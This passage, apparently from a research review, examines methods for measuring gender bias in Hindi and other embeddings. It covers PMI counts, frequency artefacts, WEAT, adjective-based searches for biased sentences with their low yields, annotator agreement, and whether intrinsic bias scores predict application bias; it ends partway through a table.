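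Another comparison avoids part of this problem by using one family of static vectors trained on different collections of text. The vectors trained on literature and on the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party newspaper, showed noticeable bias. The researchers suggest that these two collections contain more descriptive language than the others. If so, we can't assume that news text, which makes up most of IndicBERT v2's training data, is neutral.

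None of the Hindi studies in this report compares the scores of individual adjectives with ratings of this kind. Kirtane and Anand had native speakers check their occupation words, but such a check doesn't produce a rating for each word. A Hindi version of Zhu and Liu's questionnaire would be fairly cheap. It would have to present adjectives that change with gender in both their masculine and feminine forms, such as *achha* and *achhi* ("good"), or respondents might rate the ending instead of the meaning.

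### Counting neighbouring words

Human ratings measure what people believe about a word, which may differ from how writers use it. Researchers can measure usage without word vectors by counting how often an adjective occurs near words for women and near words for men.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, proposed a measure of this kind. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

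PMI(w, A) = log [ p(w, A) / (p(w) × p(A)) ]

Here p(w, A) is the probability that the adjective w occurs within a few words of any word on list A. The gender measure is the PMI with women's words minus the PMI with men's words. The term p(w) cancels, which leaves

log [ p(w | women's words) / p(w | men's words) ]

In English Wikipedia, this log ratio is 1.316 for "nurse", which means that "nurse" is about 3.7 times (e^1.316) as likely to occur near a word for women as near a word for men.

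Suppose that *gharelu* ("domestic") occurs 60 times among 100,000 words that stand near women's words, and 40 times among 200,000 that stand near men's words. The raw counts differ by a factor of only 1.5, but the men's words have twice as many neighbours, so the ratio of probabilities is 3 and its logarithm is 1.10. The measure also has a simple standard error, approximately

√(1 / count near women's words + 1 / count near men's words)

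which is 0.20 in this case. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 2.0 to 4.5. With counts of 6 and 4 in a text a tenth as long, the ratio would still be 3, but the interval would run from 0.8 to 10.6, so the difference could be due to chance. A gender score from word vectors looks equally precise in both cases.

Apart from its sign and a constant, this is the ratio that RIPA estimates from word2vec vectors under idealised conditions. Under those conditions, counting and scoring would give the same ranking. Real vectors also reflect second-order associations, which arise when two words have similar neighbours even if they rarely occur together. For example, the vector for *gharelu* could move towards the vector for "woman" because both words occur near "violence", even in different articles. A count of neighbours would not capture this.

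Counting how often an adjective appears near women's words would also avoid some effects of grammar. When *gharelu hinsa* ("domestic violence") occurs with feminine verbs, the count for *gharelu* increases only if a women's word is nearby. For adjectives that change form, one would have to add up the counts of all forms.

Valentini and colleagues compared the two approaches using the share of women in various American occupations and among people with unisex names. The table shows how each measure, computed from English Wikipedia, correlates with these shares.

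| | word2vec | GloVe | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Names | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Counts of how often words occur together do about as well as the word vectors. When occupations with more reliable counts got more weight, the PMI correlation for occupations rose to 0.79, although the correlation for names fell to 0.75. Adjectives may not give a similar result, because no census records traits such as gentleness.

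The two approaches differ more on statistical significance. For word2vec, the researchers shuffled words between the men's and women's lists and checked how often this produced an equally large score. Only the two most female occupations had significant scores. With PMI and its standard error, most occupations did. The researchers conclude that the shuffling test is too weak for short lists. However, the two tests measure different kinds of uncertainty. The standard error treats the lists as fixed, so it leaves out the effect of choosing other seed words, which was large for English professions. It also treats every occurrence of a word as independent, though one article about a nurse may use "nurse" twenty times.

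The main weakness of counting is that many pairs of words never occur together. Vectors can fill these gaps by using similar words, but counting needs longer word lists or more text. This limitation is serious for Hindi and worse for Konkani. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents (2023)* uses both methods: WEAT to test whole lists, and PMI to link single descriptive words, such as "honourable", to gender or race.

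Neither method checks whom an adjective describes. In "the woman bought a cheap phone", "cheap" is near "woman" but describes the phone. Studies of how writers describe people need the adjectives applied to those people. Jiao and Luo cite Madaan and colleagues (2018), who found that different adjectives make male and female roles in Bollywood films impressive, and Hoyle and colleagues (2019), who found that the adjectives for men and women differ in line with common stereotypes. These findings support the idea that adjectives carry information about gender stereotypes, but they don't show that a word vector captures it, because a vector mixes descriptions of people with every other use of the word.

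### Word frequency

Common and rare words tend to get different gender scores even when their use has nothing to do with gender. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) first noticed this in published English vectors. In GloVe, the 3,000 or so most common words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In word2vec, the 100 most common words leaned strongly male.

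This pattern could have come from English itself, if common words really do occur in more male contexts. To rule that out, the researchers shuffled all the words in English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion, into random order. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but removes its context, so no word has any real association with gender. They did this five times, trained new vectors on each shuffled version and averaged the scores.

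With both methods, words that occur more than about 10,000 times still leaned clearly male. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in word2vec. So the frequency effect comes from the method, and a common adjective can get a male score from text that contains no information about gender.

This is probably because the men's words are more common. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times. Vectors encode how common a word is as well as what it means, so a common adjective's vector is similar to that of "he" partly because both words are common. The test used cosines, which in effect scale vectors to length one. The result is consistent with the warning from Ethayarajh and colleagues against scaling seed vectors this way, but it doesn't show whether the plain dot product would have avoided the problem.

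The PMI measure did not clearly depend on word frequency in either the normal or the shuffled text. It leaned slightly male at all frequencies and was noisier for rare words.

Word frequency could distort the Hindi scores in either direction. If *mahila* ("woman") is more common than *purush* ("man") in a newspaper, common adjectives might score as more female than they should. The size of this shift would also depend on the seed pair. Frequency may also have weakened the Chinese correlations, because Jiao and Luo didn't control for it.

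Researchers who train their own static vectors can repeat the shuffling test to see what score each adjective gets from its frequency alone. The test is impractical for mBERT or IndicBERT v2, which would have to be retrained from scratch. A simpler check is to compare adjectives only with others of similar frequency.

### Vectors trained on the text under study

The researchers trained the vectors in the shuffling test on Wikipedia, so those vectors reflect how Wikipedia uses words. In a pretrained encoder, the vector for *gharelu* depends on the encoder's training text, which is Wikipedia for mBERT and mostly news for IndicBERT v2, even if the researcher is interested in films or school textbooks. Feeding in sentences from films or textbooks changes the context, but the model still processes them with what it learned during training. To measure how a particular body of text portrays men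 and women, it is safer to train vectors on that text, if there is enough of it.

In *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews*, Banerjee, Dutta and colleagues (2024) studied practice interviews for India's civil service exams. They collected 888 videos, of 581 male and 307 female candidates, from the YouTube channels of 14 coaching institutes. The transcripts contain 4.5 million tokens, mostly in English. The researchers trained fastText vectors on them and used WEAT to compare eight career nouns, such as "salary" and "office", with eight family nouns, such as "children" and "wedding".

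Career words were closer to the words for men, with a WEAT score of 0.29 and a spread of 0.07 over five training runs. The small spread shows that the result doesn't depend on the random starting point. The researchers describe the association as significant, but the spread isn't a test of statistical significance. A score of 0.29 would be small as an effect size, but if it is the difference between the two lists before division by the standard deviation, it could correspond to an effect size of around 1.

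A bigger problem is that WEAT doesn't measure whether a candidate's gender affects how much the interview covers career and family, which is what Banerjee and colleagues wanted to know. It measures how people in the interviews talk about men and women in general, so it can miss differences in what interviewers ask the candidates. For example, one interviewer asked a female candidate "What is the age of your kids?", which contains no word for a woman because the interviewer is talking to her.

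Simple counts come closer to an answer. The researchers compared how often each word occurs in men's and women's interviews and listed the 20 words with the largest difference in each direction. "Cricket", "engineering" and "Ukraine" were more common in the men's interviews, and "girl", "gender" and "child" in the women's. The few adjectives on the lists, such as "industrial" and "important", aren't stereotypes of either sex. The researchers also grouped the 51,278 questions by topic:

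| Topic | Share of women's questions | Share of men's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 4.19% | 1.43% |
| Engineering and technology | 4.78% | 5.96% |
| Foreign policy | 4.10% | 4.92% |
| History and mythology | 7.90% | 6.43% |

Women were almost three times as likely as men to get a question about gender equality. The other differences were much smaller. The bias is mainly in the choice of topics, and a list of female-leaning adjectives would probably not have revealed it.

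Manoj and colleagues trained fastText vectors on the Hindi part of their machine-generated text. They took a million samples in each of seven styles and tested whether career words were closer than family words to words for men. Their results show how much the two versions of WEAT can differ:

| Style | Effect size | Difference before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 1.58 | 0.73 |
| Reddit post | 1.21 | 0.58 |
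| Translation from English | 1.21 | 0.51 |
| Textbook | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| Persona | 1.15 | 0.40 |
| Blog post | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| How-to guide | 0.92 | 0.23 |

The association is strongest in stories, perhaps because stories have characters and describe family life, while how-to guides mostly address the reader. It also appears in "persona" texts, which are written from the point of view of an invented Indian person, even though the prompt for inventing these people specified gender-neutral descriptions.

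Some of it comes from the word lists. The family list includes *grihini* ("housewife") and the word for "motherhood", and the career list includes *sahab* ("sir"), all of which are gendered by definition. The pronoun *vah* is on both the men's and the women's lists, so it cancels out. *Uska* and *uski* are a worse choice because they bring grammatical gender into the measurement. They are meant as "his" and "her", but each can mean either, and the ending agrees with the gender of the thing owned.

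*Gharelu* is one of the nine family words, but it has no separate score. Manoj and colleagues also found less bias against religions, castes and darker skin in the generated text than in the web pages used as its source material. They didn't make this comparison for gender, so the association between men and careers could come from the web pages or from the models that wrote the text.

### Generated stories in Hindi and English

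*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* also examines generated text, but scores it with a pretrained model. The researchers asked six language models to write as a man, a woman or a person of unstated gender in one of 50 Indian occupations. Some prompts added a personality, such as manipulative or forgiving. The models produced 23,400 texts of six to eight sentences, including lesson plans, police reports and household task lists.

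To score the stories, the researchers compiled lists of about 200 stereotypically male or female words and put each word into short sentences like "This is ___". They used IndicSBERT to compute an average vector for the male sentences and another for the female ones. A sentence's score is its cosine similarity to the male average minus its cosine similarity to the female average, and each story gets the score of its most extreme sentence. Using the average sentence score instead would switch about one story in eight from male to female or the reverse.

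The researchers did not count adjectives in the stories. They report the percentage of stories that lean male, shown here without and then with a personality in the prompt:

| Model | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 57.3 → 64.9 | 76.6 → 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 56.0 → 68.5 | 60.0 → 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3 → 62.8 | 58.7 → 64.1 |
| Mixtral | 55.3 → 55.7 | 62.2 → 63.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.7 → 54.1 | 54.0 → 56.3 |
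| Falcon Mamba | 39.3 → 51.3 | 46.0 → 59.4 |

When given no personality, five of the six models wrote a higher percentage of male-leaning stories in Hindi than in English. The researchers suggest that India's culture and Hindi grammar strengthen the stereotypes. But these percentages depend on treating a score of zero as neutral, and the scores are very close to zero. GPT-5 nano's median score in Hindi was 0.028, so if the neutral point were 0.028 instead of 0, half of its Hindi stories would lean male instead of 76.6%. A shift of that size could easily come from the part that word and sentence vectors share, which may differ between languages.

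Grammar could also affect the scores directly. The Hindi lists include verbs with gendered endings, such as *gaya* and *gayi* ("went"), and nouns like "father" and "sister". Most of the stories are in the first person, where a male narrator writes *karta hoon* ("I do") and a female one *karti hoon*. A story can therefore move towards the male average because of its verb endings, regardless of how it portrays men. The researchers describe the Hindi lists as translations of the English ones, but the two aren't equivalent. The English adjectives for women include "byzantine" and "diabetic", while the Hindi ones include *gharelu* and the word for "devoted to her husband".

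To check the lists, the researchers tested whether IndicSBERT associates the male lists with men and the female lists with women. The effect sizes were 0.93 for Hindi and 0.94 for English. The model therefore separates the lists, but the gendered verbs make that easier in Hindi.

The researchers also asked three people to read 100 pairs of stories, 50 in English and 50 in Hindi. Both stories in a pair featured a character with the same occupation and gender, but only one story's prompt included a personality. The readers picked that story as the more stereotyped in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs, and they agreed with each other fairly well.

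The researchers take this as evidence that their score works, but they don't report whether the readers' choices matched the scores within each pair, so it is better evidence that personality prompts make stories more stereotyped. The score also measures whether a story leans male or female, while the readers judged how stereotyped it was. A story about a bold, ambitious woman engineer would lean male, but a reader might well consider it the less stereotyped of its pair.

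## Using female-leaning adjectives to find biased sentences

Training a program to recognise sexist sentences takes many examples. Collecting them by reading text at random is slow because most sentences have nothing to do with gender. Researchers can instead use the gender score to choose female-leaning adjectives and retrieve sentences that contain them. If these adjectives tend to appear in stereotypes about women, the retrieved sentences should be more likely to be biased than randomly chosen ones. Researchers can then read them and calculate the yield, the share they judge biased.

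Using adjectives to find biased sentences is a harder test of a bias score than comparing it with human ratings, because a score can match what people think of an adjective and still lead to harmless sentences. This kind of search helped build a collection of more than 5,000 biased sentences in Chinese, but in Hindi it found about six biased sentences among 400.

### The Chinese method

Zhang and colleagues developed the method to build CORGI-PM, a collection of Chinese sentences that people have labelled for gender bias. It has four steps:

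1. Each word gets a gender score, much as in the work of Jiao and Luo, but with "she" minus "he" as the direction, so that high scores are female. Words with extreme scores become search words.
2. A program collects the sentences that contain a search word.
3. A language model turns each of these sentences into a vector, which gets a gender score of its own. The program groups the sentences by search word and keeps those that score above an overall threshold and rank high enough within their group.
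4. People read the remaining sentences and label them as biased or not.

The third step could matter a lot, because sentences about domestic flights and domestic wives both contain "domestic" and can only be separated by scoring the whole sentence. Ranking within groups also stops one very common word from filling the collection. Zhang and colleagues don't report what the yield would have been without this step.

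The search used equal numbers of male and female words. Words with extreme scores included both adjectives and occupations, such as "motherly" and "choreographer" on the female side and "robust" and "fitness instructor" on the male side.

Three men and three women labelled the sentences after reading research on gender bias. They skipped any sentence they weren't sure about, then checked each other's work and dropped sentences with contradictory labels. Their agreement on whether a sentence was biased was 0.935, where 1 is perfect agreement.

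They labelled about 5,200 sentences as biased and 22,500 as unbiased, so 18.8% were biased. (The collection's advertised size of 32,900 seems to count each biased sentence twice, once as written and once corrected.) The 18.8% isn't due only to the search, because some sentences came from a source that was already about gender. Leaving out the uncertain cases also changed the percentage, but we don't know in which direction. Nobody labelled a random sample of the same text, so we can't tell how much the search words helped.

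### The Hindi experiment

Hada and colleagues tried the method on Hindi. They scored 684 adjectives from an internet list with both mBERT and IndicBERT v2, taking the dot product of each adjective's vector with the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". After normalising the scores, they used a threshold to select the most female-leaning adjectives and retrieved sentences containing them.

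The sentences came from two collections. One was the Hindi part of Kathbath, a set of sentences that paid speakers across India read aloud to train speech recognition. The other was LOIT (Lot of Indic Tweets), which contains most of the Hindi tweets from January 2017 to December 2018. The search covered 10 million of these tweets. One of the researchers then read 100 sentences for each combination of encoder and collection:

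| Encoder | Collection | Threshold | Judged biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Kathbath | 0.45 | 3% |
| mBERT | Tweets | 0.33 | 3% |
| IndicBERT v2 | Kathbath | 0.904 | 0% |
| IndicBERT v2 | Tweets | 0.904 | 0% |

The thresholds are hard to interpret. When the score is "man" minus "woman", the most female-leaning adjectives score lowest. If scores ran from 0 to 1 and the search used adjectives below the threshold, a cutoff of 0.904 could have included nearly the whole list. If the search used adjectives above the threshold, it would have selected the most male-leaning ones, unless the researchers had first reversed the sign.

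The mBERT thresholds fit the first reading better, because a larger collection can supply 100 sentences with fewer adjectives, and the cutoff for the tweets is lower. But the IndicBERT v2 threshold looks more like a cutoff for the top of a list. Hada and colleagues don't report which side of the threshold they used, which adjectives passed it, or how they chose 100 sentences if more than 100 matched, so how strongly the search words leaned female is uncertain.

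### What 200 sentences per encoder can show

Six of the 200 sentences retrieved with mBERT were biased, a yield of 3%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. None of the 200 retrieved with IndicBERT v2 were biased, which is compatible with a true yield of up to 1.9%.

To check whether the encoders really differ, suppose that they have the same true yield. Each of the six biased sentences was then equally likely to turn up in either group of 200. The probability that all six would end up in mBERT's group is

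(200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196 × 195) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397 × 396 × 395) = 0.015

The probability that all six would end up together in either group is twice that, or 0.03. The difference is statistically significant by this calculation, known as Fisher's exact test.

However, the test assumes that the sentences are independent, and sentences retrieved with the same adjective may resemble each other. A common correction divides the number of sentences by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of sentences per adjective and r is the correlation between them. With ten sentences per adjective and a correlation of 0.1, 200 sentences carry as much information as about 105 independent ones. The interval for mBERT would then be about 1% to 8%, and the difference between the encoders could easily be due to chance.

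The bigger problem is that the researchers didn't measure the base rate, the share of biased sentences in a random sample of the same text. If the base rate is 0.5%, a yield of 3% is six times what reading at random would find, but if it is 3% or more, the adjectives don't help.

For *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 comments from popular Indian YouTube channels: 1,500 chosen at random, 1,500 found with a list of keywords, and 200 that contained none of the keywords. Three Indian annotators read every comment. Of the random comments, 30.3% referred to gender in some way and 2.5% did so negatively, for example by insulting or stereotyping women.

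That 2.5% is close to mBERT's yield, but it can't be used as the missing base rate because only 46% of the Indian comments contained any Hindi, and YouTube comments differ from both tweets and news.

The study also shows that searching by keyword can work. Of the 3,200 Indian comments, 631 were negative, and about 38 of these came from the random sample. Even if all 200 comments without keywords were negative, at least 393 (26%) of the 1,500 comments found with keywords were too. The true figure is probably close to 39%, since comments without keywords are probably negative no more often than random ones. Searching by keyword therefore raised the share of negative comments at least tenfold.

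Koch and colleagues started with categories such as words for women and men, gendered insults and expectations about behaviour, rather than choosing keywords by gender score. They expanded the list with the chatbot Grok 4 and had three people familiar with India review it. Many of the keywords refer directly to gender, unlike most adjectives.

A Hindi study with a random sample would need to be larger than the original experiment. If the true share of biased sentences were 3% among those retrieved with female-leaning adjectives and 1% among those sampled at random, researchers would have to read about 770 sentences from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. A third group, retrieved with randomly chosen adjectives, would show whether choosing adjectives by gender score finds more biased sentences than using any adjectives.

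### Other searches in the same study

Hada and colleagues also tried three searches that judge whole sentences, and all of them had much higher yields.

The first search used LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, even in different languages. The queries were 100 strongly biased English sentences from the dataset in *Fifty Shades of Bias* (Hada, Seth and colleagues, 2023), which contains 1,000 sentences written by GPT-3.5 and ranked by people for bias. For each query, LaBSE found the five closest matches among 10 million Hindi sentences. Two of the researchers read 200 of these 500 matches and judged about 20% of the 200 biased.

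The other two searches covered 7,340 YouTube comments on Indian controversies, such as the hijab ban. In the first, the researchers trained mBERT on CORGI-PM's Chinese sentences to classify text as biased or unbiased. The model was 81% accurate on other Chinese sentences. It flagged 343 of the comments as biased, and a researcher who read 100 of these judged 36 to be biased. In the second, the researchers trained IndicBERT v2 on the English dataset to predict how biased a sentence is. Of the 100 comments with the highest predicted scores, 21 were biased.

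| Search | Text | Sentences read | Yield | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, mBERT | Kathbath and tweets | 200 | 3% | 1.4–6.4% |
| Adjectives, IndicBERT v2 | Kathbath and tweets | 200 | 0% | 0–1.9% |
| Similar sentences, LaBSE | News and other web text | 200 | 20% | 15–26% |
| Classifier, mBERT | YouTube comments | 100 | 36% | 27–46% |
| Scorer, IndicBERT v2 | YouTube comments | 100 | 21% | 14–30% |

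The intervals for the adjective searches don't overlap with the others, so the gap is too large to be sampling error. But this doesn't show that the other methods are ten times better. The researchers picked the YouTube videos because they expected biased or polarised comments, so a random sample of these comments might also have had a high yield. Most of the comments were in English, so the results are a poor guide to Hindi.

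LaBSE was also much more selective than the classifier. It kept 500 of 10 million sentences, or one in 20,000, while the classifier flagged about one comment in 21. A method that keeps only its best matches from a huge collection has an advantage over one that keeps more. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to run them all on the same text, take the same number of top results from each, and have readers judge the results without knowing which method found them.

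The paper's summary table also gives a yield of 92% for sentences written by GPT-3.5, but this is the share that made sense in an Indian context. Nobody labelled these sentences as biased or unbiased, so the figure doesn't belong in the comparison.

### Why the adjectives found so little

**The adjective may not describe a person.** *Gharelu* ("domestic") can describe a wife, a flight or a market. Ignoring sentences that are biased for some unrelated reason, the yield of an adjective is roughly

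share of its sentences that describe a person × share of those that express a stereotype

If one in ten sentences containing *gharelu* described a person, and three in ten of those expressed a stereotype, a search for the word would find stereotypes in 3% of its results, even though the word really is associated with women.

*Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation (2021)* dealt with a similar problem by hand. It scored 4,762 adjectives and then, starting with the most female and most male, checked whether each one suited a set of existing test sentences about people in various occupations. Hada and colleagues don't mention such a check for their 684 adjectives.

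Bias often lies in the whole sentence. One of the biased sentences in CORGI-PM reads, in translation, "But you are still a woman, even if you are strong." People usually associate its only adjective, "strong", with men, so a search for female-leaning adjectives would miss the sentence. Such a search could also retrieve sentences that reject a stereotype, such as "Women are not weak".

Sentence length might also matter. In CORGI-PM's training set, biased sentences averaged 86 characters and unbiased ones 54. Javed, Bhogale and colleagues (2022), in *IndicSUPERB*, limited Kathbath to sentences of 8 to 15 words so that people could read them aloud easily. This leaves little room to introduce a woman and then draw a conclusion from her being a woman.

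**The text may contain few stereotypes.** Kathbath's sentences come from an earlier version of the corpus behind IndicBERT v2, which consists largely of news. Javed and colleagues also told speakers to skip offensive sentences and had checkers discard recordings with objectionable content. Tweets go through no such editing, but their yield was the same. With only 100 sentences per collection, the interval for each runs from 1% to about 8%, so the true yields could be quite different.

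The LaBSE search is more informative here. It used the filtered, news-heavy corpus that Doddapaneni and colleagues compiled for IndicBERT v2, and one in five of the sentences it found was biased. So edited text does contain biased sentences, at least in a collection of 10 million, but they may be too rare for a search by adjective to find many.

**The Hindi version seems to have left out the re-ranking step.** Hada and colleagues describe how the Chinese method re-ranks sentences, but report no re-ranking of their own. If they skipped it, they tested only the first half of the method. That could explain the low yield, because re-ranking could separate sentences about domestic flights from sentences about domestic wives.

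Grammatical agreement may have distorted both the scores and the search, and the choice of layer may also have distorted the scores. Dictionaries list adjectives in the masculine form, so a search for the dictionary form *meetha* ("sweet") finds masculine nouns but misses every woman described as *meethi*. If the list from the internet contained only masculine forms, the search would have missed many descriptions of women it was meant to find.

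The experiment can't separate most of these causes. The LaBSE result makes it unlikely that the text is the only cause. The difference between the encoders suggests that the vectors or thresholds may have some effect, but both yields were low. Learning more would require reading the 400 sentences and counting how many use the adjective to describe a person.

Another useful test would replace the scored adjectives with ones that people already consider stereotypical, such as the seven that Malik and colleagues list for women. If sentences with those adjectives were also rarely biased, better vectors wouldn't solve the problem, but if they were often biased, the scores would be at fault. Re-ranking the sentences found with both lists would then show how much the missing step matters.

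### Who decides what is biased

The yields also depend on the reader's judgment. One researcher judged all 400 sentences from the adjective searches, so agreement between readers can't be measured. Because biased sentences are so rare, a few mistakes can change a yield substantially. If the reader wrongly marked 2% of unbiased sentences as biased, that would account for about four of mBERT's six biased sentences. If the reader missed half of the biased sentences, the true yield would be 6%.

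Another part of the study shows how much the standard for bias can vary. Hada and colleagues machine-translated 100 of CORGI-PM's biased sentences into Hindi, and one of them judged that only 33 were still biased and relevant to India. Some of the others probably lost their meaning in translation, but some may not count as biased in India. If only a third of the sentences that the Chinese annotators labelled as biased would also be labelled that way in Hindi, CORGI-PM's 18.8% would shrink to about 6%, which is within the interval for mBERT. Much of the apparent gap between the Chinese and Hindi results could therefore come from differences in labelling.

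Hada and colleagues also ran two field studies in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh. The first was a workshop in Lucknow with 14 women aged 18 to 24, most of them university students. In one exercise, the women made up stories about two frogs. They tended to describe the female frog as afraid, weak and unsure, and the male frog as brave and curious, although some called him stupid or said he only wanted to seem courageous. Adjectives can therefore carry gender stereotypes when people use them to describe a character.

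The women had trouble agreeing on a definition of gender bias, partly because they were tired by then. But they came up with more than 80 sentences that illustrate it, compared with about six found by searching with adjectives. Most of the women had taken part in earlier activities on gender, so others might have given different examples.

The second study, in Kannauj district, tested whether women from low-income households could label sentences for bias. It used best–worst scaling, as *Fifty Shades of Bias* did. The reader sees four sentences, A to D, and picks the most and the least biased. If she picks A as the most biased and D as the least, she has settled five of the six possible comparisons, all except B against C. A sentence's score is the share of times readers pick it as most biased minus the share of times they pick it as least biased.

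In the English study, 20 university-educated people at Microsoft Research India did the ranking. The researchers repeatedly split the answers into random halves and calculated scores from each. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.86, so the ranking was reliable.

In Kannauj, 15 women did the same task with sentences that GPT-3.5 had written in English and people had translated into Hindi. Agreement was about 0.08, close to what random answers would produce. Removing answers given in under 30 seconds raised it only to 0.11. In 30% of the answers, the woman picked the same sentence as both most and least biased. Two random picks from four sentences would match 25% of the time, so many of the answers were probably guesses.

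The task failed, so the study doesn't show whether these women share an idea of bias. In interviews, most said they hadn't understood the online training, and many found the formal Hindi difficult. About 30% of the sentences didn't fit life in rural India. Some mentioned cowboys or Thanksgiving, and others, such as "the country discovered new land", made little sense in Hindi. The study also doesn't show how the women would judge sentences from their own surroundings.

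Trained annotators with detailed instructions agree with each other much more. In *With Prejudice to None*, Sahoo, Mallela and Bhattacharyya (2023) had three women label 9,154 Hindi social media posts for social bias. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They labelled about a quarter of the posts as biased, mostly on religion, politics or individual people. The study had no category for gender, so it doesn't give a base rate for gender bias either.

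Agreement on the Indian comments in GENDIS was 0.77 (alpha), but high agreement may just mean that everyone followed the same rule. Under the instructions, "He's the man of the house" counts as negative because it enforces a gender role, though another reader might see nothing wrong with it. A rule that labels more sentences as biased would raise both the yield and the base rate, which is another reason to have the same readers measure both.

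One way to settle on a rule is to involve the people the bias affects. The Government of India's *Sanmati* describes a project that pays women to work out in workshops how gender bias appears in their own languages, and then to label sentences on that basis. The resulting rules may suit India better than translated ones, but the project's page gives no figures on agreement between labellers.

### A similar study in Bengali

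Repeating the adjective search in Bengali would help test whether agreement explains the low yield, because Bengali adjectives generally don't agree with nouns. If the yield were just as low in Bengali, agreement could hardly be the main reason.

Reaj, Das Gupta and colleagues (2026) report such a study in *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali*. They scored adjectives with mBERT and with BanglaBERT, a Bengali encoder, and they describe the formula in more detail than the Hindi paper does. The score is the adjective's cosine similarity to "woman" minus its cosine similarity to "man", converted to a standard score, so a high score means the adjective leans female. They set the thresholds to retrieve about 100 sentences per encoder from each of two collections. The yield was 3% for mBERT and 0% for BanglaBERT.

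These are the same yields as in Hindi, and many other figures match too:

| | Hindi study | Bengali study |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 684 | 684 |
| YouTube comments | 7,340 | 7,340 |
| Comments flagged by the classifier | 343 | 343 |
| Flagged comments judged biased | 36% | 36% in the text, 38% in a table |
| Scorer's correlation with human scores | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Top-scored comments judged biased | 21% | 21% in the text, 19% in a table |
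| Yield of the LaBSE search | 20% | 10% and 20% in the text, 18% in a table |
| Yield of adjectives, mBERT | 3% | 3% |
| Yield of adjectives, second encoder | 0% | 0% |

Some matches are expected when one study follows another's design. For instance, both studies trained mBERT on the same Chinese data and report an accuracy of 81%. It is less clear why separate collections of Hindi-related and Bengali comments would have the same size and the same number of flagged comments. Reaj and colleagues don't mention the Hindi study or discuss the matches.

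Reaj and colleagues name Kathbath and LOIT as the sources of their Bengali sentences. Kathbath includes Bengali, but LOIT's developer, bedapudi6788, lists only Hindi and Telugu tweets as available. The paper doesn't explain how the search obtained Bengali sentences from LOIT. Without an explanation of the source and the matching figures, the Bengali yields can't count as independent confirmation of the Hindi result.

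## Whether embedding scores predict what language systems do

A gender score that is poor at finding biased sentences might still predict how a language system treats men and women. For example, a program that sorts job applications might rate women engineers lower if "engineer" is close to "man" in its word vectors. To test this, researchers need many systems whose vectors differ in bias. They measure the gender association in each set of vectors and how unequally each finished system behaves, then calculate the correlation between the two measurements. If it is high, a quick calculation on the vectors could replace a slower test of the system.

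### Static vectors in English and Spanish

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran a large test of this kind in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, measured their bias with WEAT, and used them in systems for two tasks. They kept the vectors fixed while training the rest of each system, so any change to the vectors carried over into the system.

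The first task was coreference, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician. The test set, WinoBias, also has a version with "she", and a system that does worse on that version is relying on a stereotype about physicians.

The second task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For gender, the researchers compared the system's performance on tweets targeting women and on other tweets. They measured recall, the share of hateful tweets that the system catches, and precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful. A system with low recall for tweets about women lets abuse through, and one with low precision censors harmless tweets.

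The researchers varied the bias in the vectors by removing sentences from the training text. Removing some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", reduced the bias, while removing sentences that go against the stereotype increased it. They also adjusted finished vectors, for example by pushing "she" and "housekeeper" apart or pulling them together. In total, they compared hundreds of models.

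WEAT had no reliable correlation with the systems' behaviour:

| Task | Result for gender |
|---|---|
| English coreference | moderate positive correlation with word2vec, none with fastText |
| English hate speech | no overall correlation |
| Spanish hate speech | no positive correlation, and a moderate negative one for precision with fastText |

In the English hate speech task, the correlation for recall was positive when the researchers moved finished vectors and negative when they changed the training text. Even the unaltered vectors gave inconsistent results. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

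Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that fastText is harder to control because words share fragments, so changing one word's vector affects others. There were further problems in Spanish that would also arise in Hindi. Grammatical agreement gives each word more forms to alter, and nearly all the nouns for science and for art in the existing Spanish translation of WEAT were feminine. The researchers replaced many of these nouns with adjectives in both forms, such as *científico* and *científica* ("scientific").

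They advise against using WEAT to judge a system, but consider it useful for studying bias in human writing. Delobelle and colleagues, who reviewed measures for BERT-type models, also recommend testing the model on the task itself.

### Matching the words and the data

WEAT and the task often measured different stereotypes in these experiments. One WEAT list compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias covers jobs such as physician and secretary. A set of vectors could easily be biased about jobs but not about mathematics and the arts, or the reverse.

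In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) therefore repeated the English experiments with words taken from each task's data. For coreference, they used the jobs in WinoBias and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked words typical of hateful and harmless tweets, and of tweets about men and women. They created 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and the performance gaps.

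| Task and vectors | Words from the task | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
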